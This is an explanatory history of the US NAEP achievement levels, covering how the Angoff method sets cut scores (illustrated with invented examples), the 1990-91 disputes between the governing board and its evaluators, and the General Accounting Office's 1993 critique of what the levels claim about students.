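# The dispute over the NAEP achievement levels, and what it suggests for AI capability thresholds

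## The test, its three levels and how a cut score is set

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) is a US test of school achievement that samples of students have taken since 1969. Its reports give the share of students who reach each of three achievement levels: Basic, Proficient and Advanced. Outside evaluators rejected the method behind the levels in 1991, 1993 and 1998, but the levels are still in use, officially on a trial basis under US law. When the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Achievement Levels for Mathematics and Reading* appeared in 2017, NAEP was still using the 1992 cut scores (the points on the scale where the levels begin) in both subjects, except in twelfth-grade mathematics.

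### What NAEP measures

NAEP covers reading, mathematics, writing, science, US history, civics and several other subjects. The governing law, in the U.S. Code's *Title 20—Education*, requires reading and mathematics tests every two years in grades 4 and 8, when most students are about nine and thirteen, and less often in grade 12, the last year of school. States that take federal education money must take part in the grade 4 and 8 tests, but individual students, schools and districts may decline. State results are based on roughly 3,000 students from about 100 schools in each state. The national sample in 1992 was about 26,000 students in 1,500 schools.

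The programme also includes a separate long-term trend test, which has used many of the same questions since the 1970s. *After years of declines, young students show gains in reading and math* (Carrillo, 2026) covers its newest results, for 9- and 13-year-olds. The law exempts the trend test from achievement levels, so the dispute concerns only the main assessment.

No student passes or fails NAEP, because each answers too few questions to be measured accurately. The full pool of questions is too large for one sitting, so each student spends about an hour on a few blocks of questions that partly overlap with those given to other students. Together, the students' answers cover the subject. The National Academies explain that to calculate results for groups, analysts estimate a range of scores that would fit each student's answers and background, then use several values drawn at random from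 that range (five at first, twenty since 2013). The law also forbids federal officials to use NAEP data to rank individual students or teachers, or to reward or punish schools.

NAEP reports results for most of the subjects and grades discussed here on a scale from 0 to 500. Twelfth-grade mathematics moved to a scale of 0 to 300 when it was revised for 2005. In NAEP's first decade, its reports gave the percentage of students who answered each question correctly. Scale scores made it easier to follow a whole subject over time, but they are hard to interpret. A reader can see that an average of 280 is higher than one of 276 and still not know what to make of either. The achievement levels were an attempt to show whether such scores are good.

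### Who decides what

In a 1988 law, Congress created the National Assessment Governing Board and gave it the task of identifying achievement goals. In later laws, Congress kept that task and added conditions, including that the achievement levels have trial status.

The Governing Board makes policy for NAEP. It picks the subjects, sets the objectives of each test, has final authority over every question and adopts the achievement levels. The Secretary of Education appoints the members, but the law makes the Board independent of the Secretary in its work. The U.S. Code lists 25 seats, which go to people including governors, state legislators, school officials, teachers, principals, parents, a business representative and members of the general public. Three of the 25 must be experts in testing and measurement.

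The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), a federal agency, runs the test through contractors. A separate body adopts the levels, but the NCES Commissioner decides, after an outside evaluation, whether their trial can end.

In *A History of NAEP Achievement Levels*, Bourque (2009) likens the arrangement to a three-legged stool, with the Board responsible for policy, NCES for administration and contractors for technical expertise. Bourque, who was the Board's assistant director for psychometrics (the statistics of testing) from 1989 to 2000, concedes that policy and technical questions "overlapped considerably". The overlap seems hard to avoid, because choosing a single number as the cut score means deciding both how demanding "Proficient" ought to be, which is a policy question, and whether students with that score have the skills the label implies, which is a measurement question.

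### A point on a scale and a claim about students

Each achievement level has two main parts. The achievement-level description sets out what students at that level should know and be able to do in a particular subject and grade. The cut score is the lowest score in the level, which extends to just below the next cut score. The National Assessment Governing Board's policy, *Developing Student Achievement Levels for the National Assessment of Educational Progress* (2018), adds sample questions to illustrate each level. It also gives a general definition of each level for all subjects, and the detailed descriptions are based on these definitions.

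Fourth-grade reading shows how the parts fit together. Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, reprint a set of NAEP descriptions for it. At Basic, students should understand the overall meaning of a text and make simple inferences. At Proficient they should also draw conclusions and connect the text clearly to their own experience, and at Advanced they should be able to judge it critically. There is no number anywhere in these descriptions. The cut score supplies one, and from then on the reports treat everyone above it as a student whom the description fits. (Students below Basic have no description at all. The Board's policy rules one out, so a report can count them but has no official text on what they can do.)

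The statement that 40 percent of fourth-graders are Proficient combines a statistic, the share who scored above some point on the scale, with a claim about how well those students read. The claim can be wrong even if the statistic is accurate.

The levels also changed the kind of claim NAEP is used to make. The test was originally meant to find out what American students know and can do. The Board's 1993 statement of purpose, which the National Academies quote, presents the levels as expectations of what students "should know and should be able to do". Such expectations need a different kind of support, because a large sample and good questions are enough to establish what students know, but no sample is large enough to establish what they should know.

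The word "should" also causes trouble in the reports. Suppose a panel agrees that Proficient eighth-graders should be able to work with ratios and picks a cut score with that in mind, but many students above the cut cannot do it. The description still holds as an expectation, but it is false as an account of what those students can do, which is how most people who read "Proficient" in a newspaper will take it. In 2018, after about 25 years of reporting results by level, the Board adopted a policy that tries to fix this with two versions of the descriptions. The version that guides a panel keeps "should", while the version in published reports must describe what students in that score range do know, based on their actual answers.

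### The Angoff method, with an invented example

Specialists call the choice of cut scores standard setting. It has a long history in licensing, where panels decide what score a future nurse or lawyer needs. Those panels have a goal outside the test, which is safe and competent practice. A panel for fourth-grade reading has no equivalent, because states and districts teach different curricula and the cut score doesn't mark entry to any particular job or course of study.

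The Board used versions of the Angoff method until 2005. The method is named after William Angoff, who described it in a 1971 chapter that ETS, a US testing organisation, reissued as *Scales, Norms, and Equivalent Scores* (1984). Angoff credited the idea to Ledyard Tucker. According to Bourque, experts recommended the method to the Board because researchers had studied it more than other methods. It was also easy to explain to judges and did not require data on how students had performed.

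The judges first agree on what a borderline student, one who only just qualifies for the level, would be like. For each question on the test, each judge then estimates the probability that this imagined student would answer correctly. Judges who are uneasy with probabilities can picture 100 borderline students and guess how many would get the question right. The judges usually compare their estimates and may then revise them.

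Here is an invented case with three judges, one borderline student and five short questions, each marked right or wrong.

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Sum | 3.00 | 3.45 | 2.30 |

A judge's probabilities add up to the number of questions that, in this judge's opinion, the borderline student would get right on average. Judge A expects 3.00 out of five. The panel's figure is the average of the three sums:

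(3.00 + 3.45 + 2.30) / 3 = 8.75 / 3 ≈ 2.92 questions

That is not yet a score on NAEP's scale, and since NAEP students answer different sets of questions, a count of right answers would be no use as a common standard anyway. The conversion relies on data from real students. Statisticians use their answers to fit a curve to each question, which gives the probability of a correct answer at every point on the scale. Suppose, still inventing, that all five curves have this form:

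P(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − b)/20))

Here s is a student's scale score and b is the question's difficulty, the score at which a student has an even chance of answering it correctly. Suppose the five difficulties are 240, 260, 280, 300 and 320. The sum of the five probabilities at a given score is the number of questions a student with that score would answer correctly on average. That sum is 2.50 at a score of 280, 2.92 at 290 and 3.33 at 300, so the panel's 2.92 becomes a cut score of 290.

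The actual 1992 procedure was more elaborate. Panels had to judge a borderline student for each of the three levels, and questions that called for long answers needed a separate method. But the basic approach was the same. Judges said how they expected a borderline student to perform, and student data showed where that performance fell on the scale.

Zieky and Perie point out that a panel may use the median of the judges' sums instead of the mean, so that one extreme judge has less influence. In the toy case the median is 3.00, which moves the cut score to 292. The panel's cut score is a recommendation, and policymakers, who for NAEP are the Governing Board, may adjust it before they adopt it.

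### Why another panel would arrive at another number

Suppose Judge C falls ill and the replacement expects more of the borderline student, giving probabilities of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.45, which add up to 3.60. The panel's average rises to 3.35 questions, and the cut score rises from 290 to 300. If scores in this invented population follow a bell curve with an average of 280 and a standard deviation of 35, the share of students who reach the level drops from about 39 percent to about 28 percent, even though the students are the same.

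Real panels are bigger, so each judge has less effect on the result. Zieky and Perie cite research supporting panels of 10 to 15 judges, and NAEP has mostly used 20 to 30 per grade, in two comparable groups. A bigger panel makes the average steadier, but it can't bring the average closer to a correct answer because, according to Zieky and Perie, no "true" cut score exists. They say equally capable groups of judges will set different cuts because their opinions differ.

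Part of the disagreement is about facts. The judges have to predict the answers of a student they cannot observe. Zieky and Perie consider this much harder than rating an actual piece of work, and they recommend checking the predictions against real results. The rest of the disagreement is about values. A cut score that is too low credits students who lack the skills, and one that is too high denies credit to students who have them. Reasonable people disagree about which mistake is worse for schools, although the answer is obvious for airline pilots. A judge who wants to push schools harder may picture a stronger borderline student. The Angoff rating sheet has room for only one probability per question, so nobody can tell afterwards how much of a rating came from the judge's prediction and how much from a wish to raise standards.

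The cut score also depends on the method. According to the National Academies, Richard Jaeger, a measurement researcher, compared studies that had applied different methods to the same test and found little consistency in the cuts. *A comparison of the Nedelsky and Angoff cutting score procedures* (1980) points to one reason. In Nedelsky's older method, judges cross out the wrong answers that a borderline student could rule out and assume the student guesses blindly among the rest. On a question with four options, that allows only four probabilities of a correct answer: 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. A judge who believes the probability is 70 percent cannot record that. The study concluded that the differences between the two methods may matter more than their apparent similarity.

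### Reliability and validity

A cut score is reliable if setting it again with different judges, with different questions, on another day or by another method would give about the same result. According to the National Academies, the Board's own studies examined how closely judges agreed with each other, whether each judge was consistent across types of question, and whether cut scores were stable from one occasion to the next.

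The invented panel has the second of these problems, which is easy to miss. On the curves above, Judge A's 0.90 for the first question corresponds to a student scoring about 284, while the same judge's 0.30 for the fifth question corresponds to a student scoring about 303. Judge A was supposed to have the same borderline student in mind throughout, but the two answers are 19 points apart, a gap that averaging hides.

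Testing more students does not reduce this kind of uncertainty. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of how many students score above 290, but another panel might still have chosen 300 as the cut score. The margin of error usually reported with a survey percentage accounts for the sampling of students but not for differences among judges.

Validity is whether the cut score means what the Board claims it means. There is no true cut score, and the National Academies describe setting a standard as making policy, which can be wise or unwise but is never correct or incorrect. That applies to how high the Board sets the score. But a report's description of what everyone above 290 can do with ratios or inferences is a factual claim, and anyone with the students' answers can check it.

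Evaluators can run that check in two ways. They can compare the description with the test, to see whether the questions cover the skills it lists and whether students near the cut score answer those questions correctly. They can also compare the students' levels with their results on other exams, or with how teachers would classify them from their classwork. High reliability doesn't replace either comparison, because twenty panels could all set the cut score at 290 even if students who score 290 lack the skills in the description.

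## 1988 to 1991: the first levels and the dismissed evaluators

### "Identifying appropriate achievement goals"

The Board owed its authority over achievement levels to a short phrase in the 1988 law, which made it responsible for "identifying appropriate achievement goals" for each age and grade in each subject. A study group that reviewed NAEP for the Secretary of Education had proposed "feasible" goals a year earlier, and the Senate put that word in its bill. The House bill had nothing on the matter. The final law kept the Senate's provision but changed "feasible" to "appropriate". Vinovskis (1998), in *The Creation and Evolution of the National Assessment Governing Board (NAGB)*, found no discussion of the phrase in the conference reports on the law. (The Board commissioned this history, but Vinovskis, a historian at the University of Michigan, quotes its critics at length.)

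Congress deliberately left the provision vague. Terry Hartle, an aide to Senator Edward Kennedy who helped draft it, told the Board in May 1989 that neither congressional staff nor education experts could agree on how to word it. His explanation for the provision was that people who design a test need some idea of what children ought to know, or they can't tell what to measure. On that reading, a list of content for each grade might have been enough.

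Harold Howe, a former US Commissioner of Education, had already warned in a letter of May 1988 that the Board might use the phrase to tell schools what level of performance was acceptable, and he suggested an amendment to rule that out. Howe had supported the law and said he had never intended such a thing. He argued that children of the same age differ so widely that expecting them to reach a defined point by a particular grade "defies reality".

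The Board adopted the broader reading of its mandate almost at once. At its second meeting, in January 1989, Governor Richard Riley of South Carolina asked whether members were only to find out what a child does know or also to decide what a child should know. Chester Finn, the chair, answered that the achievement goals were a statutory responsibility and "the biggest thing ahead of us". In *It Felt Like Guerrilla Warfare*, Finn (2022) admitted, "I even exaggerated our mandate a bit", because Congress had given the Board permission to set goals more than an assignment to do so. He may have conceded too much, since the law did list the goals among the Board's duties, though it left the Board to work out what a goal was.

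The Board took its model from a 1987 commentary by reviewers for the National Academy of Education, the scholarly society whose panel later evaluated the 1992 levels. The reviewers had urged NAEP to report how many students fell into clearly described categories, perhaps novice, journeyman, highly competent and expert. They wanted the categories to describe the competence students had shown. The Board added the idea that students ought to reach a particular category.

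The Board did not say how many students should reach the standard. According to Bourque, members considered whether "goals" meant such targets and decided that setting passing rates for so decentralised a school system was beyond a national board's competence. But the state governors wanted something close to such targets, and in March 1990 their association urged the Board to set targets for raising the percentage of students who performed at the higher levels of NAEP's scales.

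### From one standard to three

The governors could use such figures to track student achievement against a national goal. One of the national education goals that came out of their September 1989 meeting with President George H. W. Bush in Charlottesville, Virginia, was that by 2000 students would leave grades 4, 8 and 12 with demonstrated competency in "challenging subject matter". Nobody had a way to measure that, and NAEP was the obvious candidate to provide one.

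On 25 January 1990 the Board heard seven hours of testimony on its plan, which then called for a single standard in each grade. The Secretary of Education sent a letter of support. Keith Geiger, president of the National Education Association, a teachers' union, thought it premature to set standards before the first state results were in, and warned of a nationally mandated syllabus. Gordon Cawelti, head of an association of curriculum specialists, wanted the country to fix its curriculum first. Albert Shanker, president of the other large teachers' union, the American Federation of Teachers, liked the idea of standards but objected to having only one. He said schools would concentrate on the pupils near the cutoff and neglect those far above or below it.

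The Board's staff had preferred a single standard because they feared that people would take several levels as an endorsement of tracking, the practice of sorting pupils into separate streams. The testimony changed their minds. They also worried that a single standard would turn into a minimum, and the country had recent experience of that. The National Academies' *Setting Achievement Levels* (2017) recounts that 37 states at the peak had pass-or-fail graduation tests of basic skills, which lost favour partly because the minimum was becoming the maximum. In the same papers, the staff wrote that appropriateness, which the law required, is ultimately "a matter of taste". They proposed to settle it by finding a consensus among educators and others on what students need for the next stage of a subject.

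On 11 May 1990 the Board voted unanimously for three levels. Its general definitions, which applied to every subject, ran roughly as follows.

| Level | In all three grades | Added for grade 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Partial mastery of the knowledge and skills that Proficient work depends on | More than minimum competency, including significant elements of standard high-school work |
| Proficient | Solid academic performance, with competency over challenging subject matter and good preparation for the next level of schooling | The knowledge, analytical skills and cultural literacy that all graduates should have for citizenship, adult life and productive work |
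| Advanced | Superior performance, beyond mastery of grade-level work | Readiness for rigorous college courses, advanced technical training or jobs that require advanced academic achievement |

The Board took the words about challenging subject matter from the Charlottesville goal. Finn said that NAEP would now report "how good is good enough", and that a descriptive process would become a normative one. Mark Musick, another member, told Robert Rothman, a reporter for Education Week, that the public would learn more from the percentage of Virginia's students who were proficient than from a state score such as 282.5.

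Rothman (1990), in *NAEP To Create Three Standards For Performance*, reported early versions of some objections that evaluators later raised. Antonia Cortese, a teachers' union officer who sat on the Board, said that neither the Board nor its judges could tell whether a score meant that a student was prepared for the next level of schooling until someone had done the studies. Finn replied that the judges would rely on their experience. A fourth-grade panel might include a fifth-grade teacher, who would know what a child needed to have mastered. The Board might also follow students over time in later studies. A fifth-grade teacher does know what fifth grade demands, but may not know whether children above a given NAEP score can cope with it.

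Paul LeMahieu, who directed testing for the Pittsburgh public schools, had a different worry. He had tried to set standards above the minimum in his district but gave up because people could not form a consistent picture of a better-than-minimal student. Two of the Board's three levels, Proficient and Advanced, depended entirely on such a picture, and the Board wanted even Basic in grade 12 to be above minimum competency.

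### The 1990 mathematics exercise

Students had already taken the 1990 mathematics test, the first with results for individual states, and the Board wanted the levels in time to report it. On 16 and 17 August 1990, 63 teachers, mathematics educators, business leaders and public officials met in Vermont to rate the questions by the Angoff method. (*NAEP Board Reconvenes Standards-Setting Group*, by Rothman (1990), gave the number as 71.) In each of three rounds they recorded what proportion of students at each level "ought" to answer each question correctly. The word "ought" made it hard to tell whether a rating was a prediction of how students would do or a judgment of how they should do. The judges also had no description of what, say, a Proficient eighth-grader could do in mathematics, so according to Bourque they had to go straight from the Board's general definitions to rating individual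 questions.

The judges expressed serious misgivings. Roy Truby, the Board's executive director, conceded that the schedule had been rushed. The Board called the judges back to Washington on 29 and 30 September for two more rounds, under procedures that a technical advisory committee had revised. The weekend fell on a Jewish holiday, and only 38 of the 63 judges came.

About six weeks later, 11 of the judges met to write the descriptions of the three levels and choose sample questions. At grade 8, for example, Basic students should understand how fractions, decimals and percents are related. Proficient students should be able to solve problems with rates, proportions and algebraic formulas, and Advanced students should be able to apply scientific notation and work out surface areas. The 11 mailed their text to the rest of the panel. Forty-five members approved it, and eight disagreed with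 part or all of it.

The panel had thus rated the questions before describing the students, an order the Board later judged to be backwards. The questions also limited what the panel could do. Bourque, then on the Board's staff, told Rothman (1990, *NAEP Unveils National Math Achievement Standards*) that the gap between Proficient and Advanced was fairly small, particularly at grade 12, partly because the test contained few advanced questions. The grade 12 standards might also be somewhat easier to meet than the others, since many of the questions had come from the grade 8 test. A twelfth-grader could therefore count as Proficient on easier terms than an eighth-grader because of the mix of questions in that year's test.

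The Board postponed its decision to hear public comment, and much of it was critical. Educators and testing experts complained that the judges' ratings were too far apart and that the levels were inconsistent from one grade to the next. In January 1991 a technical panel that advised NCES called the levels "flawed" and recommended using them only if the Board corrected them.

The Board's answer was to do the judging again with other people. At meetings in California, Connecticut, Florida and Michigan, some 211 participants rated the questions, and the Board adopted their results, expressed as percentages of questions answered correctly. The numbers from Vermont and Washington, after five rounds of ratings, were not the ones that it used. More than 70 percent of the new judges were classroom teachers. Ronald Hambleton, a testing specialist at the University of Massachusetts who advised the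 Board, thought the levels were now technically defensible but that so many teachers might have skewed them. Francie Alexander, a California education official who spoke for the Board's side, trusted teachers' judgment more than that of a broader group. (Bourque later wrote that the 1990 panels had been too one-sided, with no business participants at all. This does not match Rothman's reports of the Vermont meeting, though it may fit the later ones.)

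A repeat of this kind can test the reliability of the cut scores but not their validity. Richard Jaeger, one of the evaluators the Board had hired, made much the same point at the May 1991 meeting, which Rothman (1991) covered in *NAEP Panel Sets Three Standards For '90 Math Test*. Jaeger granted that the Board had dealt with the procedural issues, "but procedural issues are not all this is about". He said the spread of the judges' recommendations was still "unacceptably high" and there was too little evidence that the levels were valid. Alexander saw the spread as natural and said the teachers had liked not having to reach a consensus.

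The Board adopted the levels 19 to 1. "It's not rocket science," Truby said, adding that the levels were ultimately a judgment, and largely a supportable one.

### Haste and delay

Several critics had urged the Board to wait. The National Council of Teachers of Mathematics considered the process too hasty and technically flawed. The president of ETS told the Board that it could do a better job in 1994 and an even better one in 1996, and that if it moved too fast in the wrong way it would lose what it was trying to accomplish. ETS had a stake in the matter, because it ran NAEP under contract and had devised the reporting scheme that the achievement levels were meant to improve on, but it also knew the test better than anyone.

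Finn agreed that taking time would be good, but replied that "the perfect is the enemy of the good". He argued that if the country had no baseline data until 1995, it might lose its sense of urgency about improving schools. This argument is serious, because the governors had given themselves only ten years, and a measure that arrived halfway through would have been of limited use. Finn had also told the Roanoke Times that the Board wanted standards that would stay constant for years, so that later results could be compared with those of 1990 or 1992.

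By the time of the vote, though, Truby was promising that the 1990 levels would not serve as a baseline for the national goals. The Board would set the levels again for the 1992 test, and members agreed that their report should call the exercise a trial. This was a sensible concession to the critics, but it removed much of Finn's reason for hurrying, since the Board now gained only practice and early press coverage from moving quickly.

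### The evaluation and the Board's reply

The Board had hired three evaluators, through a contractor, to take part in every phase of the process and assess it while it was under way. They were Daniel Stufflebeam and Michael Scriven of Western Michigan University and Jaeger, the University of North Carolina at Greensboro researcher who had found little consistency among standard-setting methods. The original contract paid $11,000 for work up to 1 December 1990, and the Board added $7,000 for work after that.

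The evaluators' relationship with the Board was constructive at first. According to Education Week (1990), Stufflebeam told the Board in November 1990 that the effort was "important and worth pursuing" but that a number of issues needed to be resolved before it went further. The evaluators suggested improvements in interim reports that month and in January 1991. With the third report, on 5 May, they warned against releasing results without telling the public about the conceptual and technical shortcomings. At the Board's meeting that month, Jaeger and his colleagues recommended treating the levels as a single field trial and postponing any further standards until someone had studied whether the first ones did any good. The evaluators felt that the Board had not acted adequately on their third report.

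On 1 August 1991 the evaluators issued a draft of their final report. They found positive aspects in the Board's work, but described the process as "insufficiently tested and validated, politically dominated, and of questionable credibility".

The first was that nobody should use the 1990 levels, or the results based on them, as a baseline for measuring progress. The evaluators expected people to celebrate false gains and give no credit for real ones. Even an arbitrary cut score can register change if it stays fixed, but only among students who cross it, so improvement among students far below it would not show up. The Board was also already planning to set new levels in 1992. If the cut scores moved, the percentage of students reaching each level would change even if students had learned nothing more.

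Second, the evaluators concluded that the procedure should not be a model for other subjects. They called it a reasonable first attempt to set three levels on an existing test by the Angoff method, but "ridiculous as a repetition" until the Board had solved the problems it had exposed. They thought solving them would take less than a year. They recommended that in the meantime the Board suspend and redesign its work on levels, and that NCES withhold money for new projects.

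The evaluators also wrote that the Board had too few members with expertise in testing and evaluation, and they urged Congress to reconstitute it. They said the few technical people on its staff, and "even their superb consultant", Hambleton, had been powerless to act on their expertise, because the Board and a politically oriented executive director had made design decisions that neither was qualified to make. The evaluators blamed this for the chaotic course of the project, which the Board had recycled three times.

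The Board's chair, Richard Boyd, and two other members wrote to everyone who had received the draft, calling it "so thoroughly flawed as to be unsalvageable". They wrote that the evaluators had misunderstood the Board's role, "which essentially is judgmental, not technical", and had also misunderstood their own technical role and made it political. They added that the Board had followed many of the team's earlier recommendations and that the draft contained objections the team had never hinted at before. A longer rejoinder said that the evaluators had offered generalisations and no data.

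Some of this was fair, since how high to set "Proficient" was a policy choice. But the Board had also defined Proficient students as well prepared for the next level of schooling, and calling its role judgmental did not support that claim. The complaint about new objections is also weaker than it looks, because although the team may well have added some, its two main conclusions were close to what Jaeger had told the Board in May.

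The charge of politics concerned how the evaluators circulated their draft. They had marked it confidential, then sent it to about 39 people for comment without asking the Board. Some were policymakers, including congressional aides and Governor Roy Romer of Colorado, who had recently chaired the panel that tracked the national education goals. Board officials called this a "political act", arguing that only technical experts could have given informed comments. In *NAEP Board Fires Researchers Critical of Standards Process* (Rothman, 1991), Truby said that the evaluators had never believed in achievement levels and disliked having "a N.A.G.B.-type board" at all. Jaeger called the charges absurd, and "code words for saying they didn't like our conclusions".

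The Board had some reason for suspicion. The draft included a request that Congress reconstitute the Board, so it was not purely technical, and congressional aides were an obvious audience for it. But Truby's account of the team's motives is hard to reconcile with what its members had said since November, or with their estimate that the Board could fix the main problems within a year. Even if they had acted politically, their criticisms might still have been correct. Finn says the episode convinced Board members that the consultants wanted to eliminate the levels, but he also grants that, in hindsight, some of their conclusions had merit.

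According to Vinovskis, the Board consulted the Department of Education's lawyers and took steps to end the contract, but then discovered that the evaluators had already completed it. People have usually described this as a firing, as in Rothman's headline, and Finn wrote in 2022 that the contract "was soon canceled". The Board could still refuse to pay for any more editing, which was the reason Truby gave at the time, and ignore the result. The evaluators sent in a revised final report on 23 August 1991, and the Board did not acknowledge receiving it. It did not suppress the criticism, however, and Truby gave the draft, with the Board's rejoinder, to anyone who was interested.

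### The first results and a second critique

The dispute did not delay the results for long. At the start of October 1991, just before the Board released its report, Rothman (1991) gave the main findings in *Four-Fifths of Students Fail To Attain Proficiency in Math, Report Shows*. Fewer than 20 percent of students showed competency over challenging subject matter, and in each of the three grades more than a third failed to reach Basic. Romer had already said that the national goals panel would use the figures, with appropriate caution, as "the best judgment we have". Leaders of the House education committee were less sure whom to believe and asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditors, to review how the Board had set the levels.

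Another team of researchers had meanwhile studied the same levels under a mandate from Congress, so the Board could not attribute their criticism to a quarrel with its own contractors. *The validity and credibility of the achievement levels* (Linn, Koretz and colleagues, 1991) examined whether the levels were reasonable and technically adequate. Daniel Koretz, who also sat on the technical panel that had called the levels flawed in January, had warned in May that the public might mistake them for the performance students needed to advance to higher mathematics.

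The Board's own definitions encouraged that reading by making predictions about students' futures. The lasting criticism from Linn and colleagues was that NAEP data could not validate those predictions, a conclusion Stufflebeam's team also reached. NAEP tests a cross-section of students at one point in time and does not follow them, so its data cannot show how a fourth-grader who scored above the Proficient cut in 1990 did in fifth grade, or how an Advanced twelfth-grader did in college. Adding judges or rounds of rating would not have supplied that information.

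In 1993 the Board rewrote the definitions without the predictions. It still described Proficient students as having "demonstrated competency over challenging subject matter", but no longer as well prepared for the next level of schooling. Advanced now meant only superior performance beyond Proficient. Cortese had questioned the claim about preparation in May 1990, the month the Board adopted it.

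## 1992 and 1993: the General Accounting Office on what the scores were said to mean

### A referee for the House

On 7 October 1991 William Ford, who chaired the House Committee on Education and Labor, and Dale Kildee, who chaired its subcommittee on schools, asked GAO to review how the Board had set the 1990 levels. They had a damning draft from the evaluators and a reply calling the draft unsalvageable, neither of which a layman could easily check. The committee's counsel, John Jennings, said GAO was to judge whether Stufflebeam's team or the Board was right.

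According to Vinovskis, the committee's relationship with the Board had been strained since 1988, when the committee's previous chair and 13 other Democrats objected to three nominees for the first Board and called its two testing experts underqualified. In 1990 the House voted to limit the Board's running costs to $1 million a year, but the Senate did not act on the limit, and by 1992 the Board was spending nearly $3 million. Board members had some reason to see the request as unfriendly, though that does not affect whether the auditors' reasoning was sound.

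### The interim letter

Eleanor Chelimsky, an assistant comptroller general at GAO, wrote to the two chairmen on 11 March 1992 that her staff had found "problems of procedure, of reliability, of validity, and of reporting". The reporting problem, according to Rothman's *G.A.O. Assails Standards-Setting Process for NAEP* (1992), was that the Board had published the 1990 results without disclosing their limitations. The Board had issued them on its own authority, and NCES officials told the auditors that the results "probably would not have passed" the statistical review NCES carries out before publishing anything.

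The auditors were more worried about the Board's plans for 1992. The Board had already hired American College Testing (ACT) to set that year's levels, and planned to organise the results around them. GAO thought this premature. Its letter, *National Assessment Technical Quality* (1992), said that the Board had made only a cursory review of other methods and had not analysed the limitations of its own. The auditors were not sure that the approach would ever suit NAEP.

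Two of the auditors' doubts applied however carefully the judges worked. Three levels might require more hard questions to identify Advanced students, and the auditors feared that this would make NAEP less reliable. If the test stays the same length, each added hard question replaces an easier one that gives more information about most students. Results by level also cover a whole subject, so a school cannot use them to find out whether its pupils are weak in geometry or in algebra.

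GAO also said that the Board had started work with "the slenderest of technical resources", chiefly one psychometrician on its staff and one part-time consultant, presumably Bourque and Hambleton. It suggested that the Board either decide what NAEP should do and leave NCES to work out how, or acquire more expertise of its own. GAO thought the first option more feasible. Truby replied that it was "just wrong" to describe the Board as isolated from the technical community, since it had consulted a wide range of experts. He repeated that the first effort had been a trial, but said the Board would consider whether levels should be the only way of reporting results.

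### Good on the whole test, but good at what?

The final report, GAO's *Educational Achievement Standards*, came out on 23 June 1993 with the subtitle "NAGB's Approach Yields Misleading Interpretations". GAO accepted that the Board's cut scores picked out moderate, strong and outstanding performance on the test as a whole, but it objected mainly to what the Board said about the students who reached those scores.

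The Board intended its levels to reflect "mastery of different material". A Proficient student was supposed to have mastered content that a Basic student hadn't, not just to have answered more questions correctly. But the Angoff method produces a total score, which doesn't show which questions a student got right.

Suppose an eighth-grade test has 20 questions, four on each of five topics, and the cut score for Proficient is 12 correct answers.

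| Topic | Nora's correct answers | Luis's correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions and decimals | 4 | 2 |
| Measurement | 4 | 1 |
| Geometry | 3 | 1 |
| Rates and proportions | 1 | 4 |
| Algebraic formulas | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 12 | 12 |

According to the Board's 1990 description, Proficient eighth-graders can solve problems that involve rates, proportions and algebraic formulas. Luis can do that, but Nora, who has the same total and the same label, got one of those eight questions right. "Strong performance on the test as a whole" fairly describes both of them if their total of 12 is a strong score.

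The problem would arise even without such lopsided students, who are rare because students who do well in one part of mathematics tend to do well in the others. In the invented panel used earlier to explain the Angoff method, the judges on average gave the borderline student a 45 percent chance of answering the fourth question correctly. On the invented curves, a student exactly at the resulting cut score of 290 has a 38 percent chance. If mastery of a skill means answering such a question correctly four times out of five, a student needs a score of about 328. About 39 percent of students in the invented population score above 290, but only about 9 percent score above 328. A description that credits everyone in the level with the skill tested by the fourth question would therefore be wrong about most of them, even if the judges had made no mistakes.

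GAO concluded that the scores "do not necessarily imply" that students have mastered the items or are ready for the later life, work and study described in the Board's definitions. It blamed this partly on procedural problems and partly on the attempt to use one standard for two purposes. The Board wanted each cut score to show how good was good enough, a standard of overall performance, and also what students at that level knew and could do, a standard of mastery. One number can serve both purposes only if students acquire skills in much the same order and the questions match that order. That is a strong assumption, and it has to be tested against students' answers.

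### The faults of the 1990 exercise

GAO also found faults in how the Board ran the 1990 exercise. The Board had started from a well-known method but changed it in untested ways. The judges had not worked from agreed standards, which fits the fact that they rated the questions before anyone had written the descriptions. They also got no help in judging students who met the expectations for the lower levels.

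This last fault follows from the idea that each level covers different material. If a Basic student is one who has mastered the Basic material, a judge still has to estimate how that student would do on a question about Proficient material, and the expectations for Basic students do not determine that estimate. One judge might assume that these students would be guessing, and another that they would know about half of the material.

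The auditors also asked how a board with access to good advice had got into this position. They looked at three of its decisions and found that it had made better use of technical information in two of them. In the third, setting the achievement levels, the Board believed it was carrying out a policy function that needed minimal technical support, and it did not see the need to check whether its interpretations of the scores were valid. GAO worried less that the Board ignored experts than that its procedures did not ensure it would notice when it needed them. GAO traced the trouble to much the same belief that the Board had expressed in 1991, when it told its evaluators that its role was essentially judgmental, not technical.

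### What GAO would have done instead

GAO found that NAEP's existing scale could express standards for overall performance on the material of a grade, and it identified several ways to set them. But it thought NAEP's design made the scale a poor measure of knowledge in specific areas, so new tests would be needed to find out whether students had mastered particular content.

Chelimsky's staff had seen tests of that kind while studying Canada for the same House committee. *Student Achievement Standards and Testing* (Chelimsky, 1993), testimony given that February, described how Canadian provinces first set standards for a course or grade and then built tests based on them. Most provinces kept the examinations that certified individual students separate from the assessments that monitored the system. The Board had instead added standards to an existing test. However, Chelimsky said that nobody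 knew whether the provinces' efforts had improved achievement.

Standards for overall performance would have been easier to defend, but they would have lost much of the levels' appeal. A parent could have learned, for example, that 20 percent of eighth-graders performed strongly in mathematics, but not what those students could do.

The main recommendations, which GAO lists with a note on what became of each, were these:

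- The Board should withdraw its instruction to NCES to publish the 1992 results primarily by level. NCES should keep to conventional reporting until someone had shown an alternative to be sound.
- The Board and the NCES Commissioner should review the whole approach together. At an early stage the Commissioner should decide whether it would necessarily produce invalid interpretations, and if so, they should abandon it.
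- The Board should stop applying the 1990 approach to future tests and explore alternatives with NCES, weighing their purpose, feasibility, cost, fairness, credibility and usefulness.
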